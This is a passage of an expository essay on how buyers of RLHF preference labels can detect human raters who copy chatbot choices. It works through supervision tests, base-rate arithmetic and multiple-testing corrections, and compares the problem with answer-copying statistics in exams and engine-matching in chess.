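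Supervision can change a rater's behaviour even if the rater wasn't copying. A rater who normally skims may read carefully while someone is watching, and Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that careful reading can raise agreement with models. A copier's agreement should fall under supervision, so a rise points to carelessness in the unsupervised work rather than copying. An honest rater could also do worse because of nerves. The pairs in both settings should come from the same project and be assigned at random, because a harder batch would lower agreement whether or not the rater had been copying.

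### Changes over time

A rater's past labels can serve as a baseline when a supervised session isn't practical. If the rater agreed with the judge on 70% of pairs for months and then on 90% the following week, a stable taste for the responses models tend to choose doesn't explain the change.

To detect such a jump, an auditor can keep a running total, as in the earlier 60-label calculation, but reset it to zero whenever it would become negative. The reset prevents months of honest work from cancelling out the new evidence. If the alarm is set at 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), the total would typically reach that level about 60 labels after the rater started copying every choice. An honest rater whose rate stayed at 70% would set off the alarm at most about once per 1,000 labels on average.

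The method can't catch someone who has used a model since the first day. Honest raters' agreement can also jump. A new version of the guidelines might raise it across a whole project, as the clearer codebook did for the political texts, so the auditor should compare the rater's change with that of others who worked on the same batches. A gradual rise is harder to interpret than a sudden one, because the rater may be using a model more often, learning the job or, if heavy AI use does change taste, coming to like what models like.

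An auditor can run a sharper test when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, because a copier's choices change that day, while an honest rater has no reason to change. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same pairs, keeps the pairs on which they disagree, and checks whether the rater goes from matching the old version to matching the new one on the date of the update.

This test can distinguish a copier even from an honest rater whose tastes matched the old version's. Suppose such a rater sides with the new version on 10% of the pairs where the two versions disagree, both before and after the update, while a copier goes from 10% to 90%. Each of the copier's labels on these pairs after the update then adds about 1.76 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio on average, so four labels would typically be enough for a ratio of 1,000. If the versions disagreed on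 15% of pairs, getting four such labels would take about 27 ordinary pairs. Distinguishing a copier from a rater who honestly sides with the new version 55% of the time would take about 24 such labels, or 160 ordinary pairs.

No published audit appears to have tried this. The auditor must know which chatbot the rater uses and when its model changed, and must have either the old version's saved choices or access to that version. The auditor's own set-up must also stay the same, because a careless change of format could easily look like a model update. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge had to answer, the judge gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of 500 pairs, and almost all the switches from one response to the other went in the same direction.

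### Asking about past choices

Showing a suspected rater an old pair and asking why they chose as they did is an unreliable way to tell whether they copied the choice, because honest people are also bad at explaining their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 Prolific participants compared chatbot responses and then justified their choices. Four times each, the justification page showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

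Many raters went on to explain why the response they had rejected was better. Their explanations were about as long as explanations of choices they had actually made, and took about as much time to write. An honest rater may therefore defend a choice they never made, so failing to remember or defend the real one is poor evidence of copying. A rater who did copy can read the two responses during the interview and invent a reason.

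Asking a rater about past choices can still lead to a confession, as it did with the dismissed OpenAI contractor. Unless it does, the auditor would learn more by spending the same time supervising the rater on new pairs.

### Whether an indistinguishable label does harm

A buyer might reasonably ask why copied labels matter if nobody can tell them from honest ones. Reward model training uses only the labels, so if copied and honest labels have the same probabilities on every pair, and each copied label comes from a separate run, the resulting reward models will differ only by chance. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer attentive human coders to capable models on quality alone. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) argues that a model may justifiably replace people when it represents the rest of the group at least as well as an individual annotator does.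 Even the conditioned score of Zhang and colleagues gives zero to both a copier and an honest rater who always sides with the model.

Whether the difference matters depends partly on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or, as representatives of the public, have authority to decide how a chatbot should behave. A label copied from a model serves the first role as well as any other if it matches the developer's judgment, but it can't serve the third even if every choice is identical to the rater's own, for much the same reason that an accurate forecast can't replace an election. Coyne notes that raters can plausibly claim this authority only as a random or representative group, which many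 paid pools aren't.

When raters' labels serve as evidence of which response is better, the main objection to copying them from a model is that they aren't independent. An audit will fail to separate people from models long before the two have identical probabilities of choosing each response, and the remaining differences matter when a buyer combines labels. Suppose three honest raters each pick the better response on 80% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right on 89.6%. If all three copy the same model's answers, and the model is also right on 80%, their majority is right on only 80%. Each rater is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the buyer has paid for two extra labels per pair that add no information.

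Using several different models only partly solves this. Ai and colleagues found that the majority vote of eight frontier models predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. Copied labels can also make a buyer's checks on models unreliable. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that suggestions pulled people's labels towards a model, which then scored much better against those labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

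A model can also crowd out minority views without looking unusual. If 60% of people prefer concise replies, 40% prefer detailed ones, and the model always picks the concise one, two random people agree on 52% of pairs, while the model agrees with a random person on 60%. It would therefore look like a better-than-average rater. If it supplied a fifth of the labels, the share for concise replies would rise from 60% to 68%, and the reward model's score gap between the two styles would grow from 0.41 to 0.75. Omar and colleagues found that a simulated model following the larger of two groups usually passed their test, even though it ignored the smaller one. They recommend testing each group separately when a buyer wants to represent both.

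Trying to remove copied labels can do similar damage. Suppose that no one in a pool uses a model, 30% of raters share the models' preference for detailed replies, and an agreement test removes half of that group. The share who prefer detail falls from 30% to about 18%, so the data understate how similar people's tastes are to the models'. The removed raters may also be among the best. On the political texts, the attentive coders agreed with models far more than the crowd workers did, so a limit on agreement would have removed attentive coders before crowd workers.

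Expelling raters can greatly change the final data, as when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters and the harm labels changed. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of expelling raters for agreeing with models, but a buyer can estimate it by training one reward model with the suspected raters' labels and one without them. If the two models behave alike, the buyer has little to gain from expelling people on agreement alone. If they differ, the buyer still has to find out whether the suspected raters copied a model or have different tastes.

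## Setting a threshold and acting on a flagged rater

An auditor has to choose a cut-off before acting on an agreement rate, and any cut-off that catches most model-assisted raters will also catch some honest ones. Whether most flags are right depends on how much honest raters differ and on how many raters in the pool use models.

### One pool worked through

Suppose a pool has 1,000 raters, and 50 of them (5%) submit a model's choice on every pair. Honest raters agree with the auditor's model judge on 70% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Model-assisted raters agree with it on 90% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Agreement rates in both groups follow a bell curve, and the auditor flags every rater whose rate is above 85%.

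That cut-off is 15 / 7 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations above the honest average, and about 1.6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. It is 5 / 3 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations below the average for model users, so about 95% of them exceed it. The auditor therefore flags

- 950 × 0.016 ≈ 15 honest raters
- 50 × 0.95 ≈ 48 model-assisted raters

About three in four flagged raters used models. The other quarter are honest, even though the false positive rate is only 1.6%, because honest raters outnumber model users 19 to 1. If only 1% of the pool used models, the same cut-off would flag 16 honest raters and nine or ten model users, so most flags would be wrong.

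The chance of model use also varies widely among the flagged raters. It is 23% for someone at exactly 85%, 73% for someone at 88% and 88% for someone at 90%, so a rater who only just exceeds the cut-off is probably honest.

The test catches few raters who use a model on only some of their pairs. If the 50 users copy on half their pairs and average 80% agreement, again with a standard deviation of 3 points, the auditor flags two or three of them along with the same 15 honest raters, so about six flags in seven are wrong. Raising the cut-off to 90% would reduce the number of honest raters flagged to two, but the auditor would miss half of the people who copy on every pair and practically everyone who copies on half.

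### Why more labels don't remove the error

These figures assume that the auditor knows each rater's long-run agreement rate. With a limited number of labels, chance spreads the observed rates more widely:

| Labels per rater | Honest raters flagged | Full-substitution raters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 42 | 47% |
| 200 | 24 | 46 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 47 | 74% |
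| No limit | 15 | 48 | 76% |

More labels help at first, but 15 honest raters stay above the cut-off no matter how many labels the auditor collects, because they agree with the model that often.

If an auditor assumes that every honest rater has a true rate of 70%, collecting more labels will make the auditor more certain that an honest rater with a higher rate is using a model. After 1,000 labels, an honest rater at 85% would be about ten standard errors above 70%, even though about one in 60 honest raters in this pool has a rate of 85% or higher.

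The figure of 15 is uncertain. If the standard deviation among honest raters were 8 points instead of 7, the auditor would flag 29 honest raters. An estimate of the standard deviation from 20 verified raters could easily be wrong by that much, since its standard error is more than a point.

### Combining agreement, time and consistency

A second kind of evidence can help in cases where collecting more labels doesn't. The auditor could multiply the likelihood ratios for agreement rate, response times and repeat consistency if these measures were independent among honest raters and also among model-assisted raters. They are not independent if, within either group, one trait affects several of them.

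Careful reading is probably such a trait. Suppose that a fifth of honest raters are unusually careful, which raises both their agreement with the model and their repeat consistency:

| Raters | High agreement | High consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful honest raters | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Other honest raters | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| All honest raters | 10% | 30% | 6% |
| Model-assisted raters | 90% | 90% | 81% |

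High agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90 / 10 = 9, and high consistency has one of 90 / 30 = 3. Multiplying them gives 27, but the correct ratio for both together is 81 / 6 = 13.5. With a base rate of 5%, the correct ratio implies a 42% chance that the rater used a model, while 27 implies 59%, which wrongly makes model use look more likely than not.

Agreement with two reference models overlaps even more. If both models make the same choice on every test pair, agreement with the second adds no evidence, and multiplying the two ratios would square the first. Adding z-scores (the number of standard deviations by which each result exceeds its expected value) as if they were independent also counts shared evidence twice. Two independent z-scores of 3 combine to 6 / √2 ≈ 4.2, which would occur by chance about once in 90,000 cases. If their correlation is 0.5, they combine to 6 / √3 ≈ 3.5, which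 would occur about once in 3,800.

Signs of model use are most useful in combination when they have different innocent explanations. Suppose a rater sides with the models on most disputed pairs and chooses too quickly to have read the responses. A careful reader would need more time, and a random clicker wouldn't match the models so often. An honest skimmer who always picks the longer response could still show both signs, so the auditor should include pairs on which the models prefer the shorter one.

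To allow for overlap, the auditor can count how many verified raters show each combination of signs. This takes a lot of raters, because only about six of every 100 honest raters in the example would show both signs. The alternative is to train a classifier on known cases. In *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020) did this with a mock psychology exam. They had some students cheat, either with advance knowledge of the questions or by colluding, then calculated 18 indicators from the answers, response times and changes of answer. A classification tree, which sorts people by a series of thresholds, caught 42% of the cheats and cleared 99% of the other students. In the pool of 1,000 raters, the same rates would produce 21 correct flags and nine or ten wrong ones.

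The number of changed answers was the most important predictor in that tree. Labelling software could similarly record how often a rater selects one response and then switches before submitting. A rater who checks a chatbot after forming a view should switch towards the model's choice more often than away from it. Raters who change their minds without a chatbot will sometimes switch the same way, so this measure too needs a baseline from verified raters.

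### Testing many raters against many models

Checking 1,000 raters against ten models takes 10,000 comparisons. If the check against each model wrongly flags 1.6% of honest raters and the checks are independent, 15% of honest raters will exceed the cut-off for at least one model. That is 142 people, compared with 15 when checking against a single model. The real number would be lower because models resemble each other, but still well above 15.

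The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, the threshold for each of the 10,000 comparisons must be 0.05 / 10,000, or one in 200,000. This corresponds to a z-score of 4.4, which few model-assisted raters would reach.

A less severe method, which Benjamini and Hochberg devised, limits the share of flags that are wrong. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, recommend it for exams. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each rater, which is the chance that an honest rater would agree with the model at least that often. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

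p-value ≤ (position in the list / number of tests) × permitted share of false flags

and flags everyone up to that position. With one reference model and a permitted share of 10%, the cut-off in the invented pool would rise to just under 89%. The auditor would flag about 36 raters, three or four of them honest.

The p-values must account for the spread among honest raters as well as chance. An honest rater at 85% has a p-value of 0.016 if the auditor allows for this spread, but after 1,000 labels the p-value is practically zero if the auditor ignores it. The guarantee also assumes that honest raters' results are independent of each other. That assumption could fail if one vendor had trained a whole group to value the same things as the model.

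An auditor can use a less strict threshold for a rater already suspected for another reason, such as a browser record, than for one found by scanning the pool. Wesolowsky (2000) makes this point about students in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*. If an invigilator has reported two students, a z-score of 3 for the similarity of their answers is strong evidence. But comparing everyone in a class of 400 involves 79,800 pairs, and about 108 of those would exceed 3 by chance.

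### Answer-copying statistics in exams

Examiners have spent decades on a similar problem, since a ticked box has no writing style either. One common statistic, Wollack's omega, compares a suspected copier with a suspected source. For each question i, the examiner estimates πᵢ, the probability that the suspect would have given the source's answer without copying. This depends on the question and on the suspect's ability. If M is the number of identical answers, then

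ω = (M − Σπᵢ) / √(Σπᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

Suppose πᵢ is 0.6 on 30 questions and 0.3 on 20. The expected number of matches is 24, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so 36 matches give an omega of about 3.6.

Romero and colleagues set their threshold at an omega of about 3.1, which in theory falsely accuses one pair in 1,000. They checked this rate on 100,000 pairs of Colombian students who sat the same exam in different rooms and so couldn't have copied from each other. The version of omega they recommend wrongly flagged between 0.5 and 1.1 pairs per 1,000 on the 12 exams they studied. Some other indices flagged more than two per 1,000, so an auditor shouldn't trust a theoretical error rate without this kind of check.

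A strict threshold misses many true cases. In a comparison by the exam consultancy Alpine Testing (2022), omega detected 91% of true cases at a threshold of 1.96, 53% at 3.09 and 9% at 4.26.

Examiners don't usually rely on similarity alone. Wesolowsky ran a related test on more than 40 university classes, and students faced a charge only if they had also sat next to each other. In one class of 348, the test flagged six pairs, and all six had adjacent seats. Across all the classes, only one flagged pair had been in different rooms.

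The seating plans also gave evidence against the most common defence, that the students had studied together. If shared study produced such similar answers, the test should have flagged many friends who sat apart, but it flagged hardly any.

Part of this method works for preference labels. An auditor can set πᵢ to the share of verified raters who side with the model on pair i, so that matches on easy pairs count for little. The adjustment for ability is harder to apply. An examiner can use an answer key to estimate a student's ability from the total score, then look for matches that ability doesn't explain, especially shared wrong answers. Preference labels have no answer key, so an auditor could only adjust for how often the rater generally sides with models. That would remove the evidence of model use, because frequent agreement with models is the behaviour under suspicion.

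A preference audit also can't use a seating plan to rule anyone out, because any rater with a phone can consult a chatbot. Similar tastes are therefore a much better defence for a rater than studying together was for Wesolowsky's students. Wesolowsky notes that even in exams, no purely statistical method can detect a student who copies a perfect paper in full.

Wesolowsky thought that such tests had a more important use in estimating how common cheating is. An auditor can do this without identifying anyone. In the invented pool, 6.3% of raters exceed the cut-off, compared with 1.6% of honest raters and 95.2% of model users. The estimated base rate is

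(6.3 − 1.6) / (95.2 − 1.6) ≈ 5%

which is correct. A buyer could use this figure to decide whether closer checks are worth the cost.

### Engine-matching in chess

Chess is closer to preference labelling in one respect, because the suspected source is a machine. Chess engines are programs that play far better than any human, and a player can cheat by consulting one during a game. Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, describes a test of how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice. The expected match rate depends on the player's rating, a number calculated from past results. A player rated 2100, a strong amateur, should match the engine Stockfish on about half of all moves. The expected rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800, which is close to the world's best.

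Regan's system has two stages. The first is a quick screening test that compares each player with broad averages for the rating, and it can produce implausible scores. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s got a screening score five standard deviations above expectation despite taking only four points from nine games. Regan treats such scores only as a reason to look further. The full test takes hours per game and estimates how likely a player of that rating was to find each move in the positions that arose. It often clears the player because the positions had more obvious best moves than usual.

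FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), the rules of the International Chess Federation, combine three of Regan's tests into one z-score. The thresholds depend on where people play and what other evidence exists:

| Situation | Threshold | Frequency by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Online, statistics alone | 4.25 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| In person, statistics alone | 5.00 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| Other evidence available | 2.50 | About 1 in 160 |

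Above the first two thresholds, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut that presumption in any disciplinary case. Other evidence can include video, physical evidence and the opinions of expert players.

The thresholds for in-person and online chess differ because the base rates of cheating differ. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person and one in 50 online. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* gives the example of a z-score of 4, which occurs by chance about once in 30,000 times. The odds that an in-person player with this score cheated are only about 3 to 1 (30,000 divided by 10,000). Online, with a cautious base rate of one in 100, the odds are 300 to 1.

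An auditor could adopt the two stages, the allowance for difficulty, and the lower threshold when other evidence exists, but the high thresholds don't transfer. In the invented pool, a z-score of 4.25 would require agreement with the model on 99.75% of pairs, and a z-score of 5 would require 105%, which is impossible. A typical copier, at 90%, is only 2.9 standard deviations above the honest average. High thresholds might work on disputed pairs. If honest raters sided with the model on 30% of those pairs, with a standard deviation of 12 points, a copier at 90% would have a z-score of 5. Nobody seems to have measured that standard deviation.

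The main obstacle is that raters have no equivalent of a chess rating, which is based on results over many games and indicates where in the range from 39% to 61% a player should fall. Most honest raters in the invented pool fall between 56% and 84%, and no public record indicates where in that range a given rater should fall. The nearest substitute is the rater's own agreement rate in a supervised session.

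### Choosing a response

A buyer can respond to a flag in four ways, so the choice isn't limited to ignoring it or dismissing the rater. The more a response would harm an honest rater flagged by mistake, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

| Response | Evidence to require | Cost to an honest rater |
|---|---|---|
| More labels, mainly on disputed pairs | Agreement above a low cut-off | Almost none |
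| A supervised session | High agreement that continues on new pairs | Some time, which the buyer should pay for |
| Lower weight in training | Strong evidence, but no practical way to supervise | Less influence on the data |
| Removal | An admission, a clear fall in agreement under supervision, or strong evidence from outside the labels | The job |

The low cut-off of 78% matters for detecting partial use because it would flag 37 of the 50 raters who copy on half their pairs. It would also flag about 120 honest raters, so firing everyone in the group would be unjustified, but sending them some extra disputed pairs in their ordinary work takes little effort and harms nobody.

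A supervised session greatly reduces mistakes. Suppose the auditor invites the 63 raters above 85%, and the session catches 80% of copiers while wrongly implicating 1% of honest raters. On average, about 38 copiers and 0.15 honest raters would fail, so the buyer would wrongly remove an honest rater in roughly one audit out of seven. This assumes that honest raters above the cut-off are no more likely than other honest raters to fail the session. The session requires about 80 supervised labels per rater, or about 5,000 in total. For raters who copy on half their pairs, the auditor would need about 375 labels in each setting.

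The auditor can give a flagged rater's labels less weight by multiplying the loss on each one in reward model training by a number below 1. If the auditor puts the chance of model use at 76%, a weight of 0.24 is a reasonable start. The rater keeps the work, and the buyer loses less if the suspicion is wrong. However, lowering the weight of everyone with a high agreement rate still pushes the data away from the tastes that people share with models.

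The buyer can also set the bar for removal by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Removal is worthwhile only if the chance of model use exceeds

cost of removing an honest rater / (cost of removing an honest rater + cost of keeping a model user)

If wrongly removing someone is 20 times as bad as keeping a model user, removal is justified only when the probability that the rater used a model is above 20/21, or about 95%. In the invented pool, 76% of flags are correct, which is well below that threshold.

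The US medical licensing exam (USMLE) programme has penalised examinees because of patterns in their answers. In 2024, it invalidated the scores of a group of examinees after finding anomalies associated with Nepal, and required them to take new validation exams. According to MDedge, a medical news site, one doctor's lawsuit quoted the grounds as improbable similarity to other examinees' answers, unusually high performance and abnormal response times. The validation exam resembles a supervised session, but these examinees lost their scores before taking it. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reported that a judge dismissed the suit because the doctors had signed releases and hadn't stated valid discrimination claims, which doesn't settle whether the statistics were sound.

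Rating companies seem to act faster. Mercor's removals are immediate, and one contractor showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing issues with the "authenticity" of their work. The secrecy OpenAI requires of its reviewers makes it hard for an honest rater to answer the charge. FIDE, by contrast, must tell an accused player in writing about any case its investigators don't unanimously dismiss, and let the player submit statements and documents. A buyer could likewise give the rater the agreement figures and a chance to respond, while keeping the planted pairs secret.

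### Validating the test with known cases

An auditor can't learn a test's error rates from a pool in which nobody knows who used a model. The best remedy is to pay verified raters to use one openly on some pairs. For each rater, the auditor would assign pairs at random to three conditions:

1. The rater judges the pair unaided.
2. The rater pastes it into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's choice.
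3. The rater reads the pair, consults the chatbot and then decides.

The software should record times, changes of choice and the chatbot's answer. Random assignment prevents raters from giving all the hard pairs to the model, so any difference between conditions comes from how they worked. But real raters choose when to use a model, so a fourth batch should let participants decide and mark the pairs on which they used it. Some participants should also get a bonus for escaping detection, because people who have permission to copy have no reason to hide it.

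The auditor should set the cut-off with one group of raters and measure errors with another, which should include people using at least one chatbot that the first group didn't use. About 60 people who copy from a chatbot are enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within ten percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate takes far more people. If the test flags none of 300 honest raters, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 honest raters, with none flagged. Few buyers could directly check thresholds as strict as those in chess, but they could at least apply the first criterion in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, that a safe test's scores follow the expected bell curve across a population.

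It is unclear whether any public dataset contains preference labels from consenting people, with a record of which labels they copied from a model. Zhang and colleagues added simulated copiers to real labels, and Li and colleagues compared human labels with labels taken directly from models. Romero and colleagues simulated copying by overwriting some of one student's answers with another's. Ranger and colleagues studied real people who were told to cheat, but on an exam. Schroeder and colleagues recorded which participants had seen a model's suggestions, but the participants were choosing themes for conversation extracts. None of these studies provides the data needed, so a buyer who wants to know how a test performs on raters who copy from a model will probably have to collect it.
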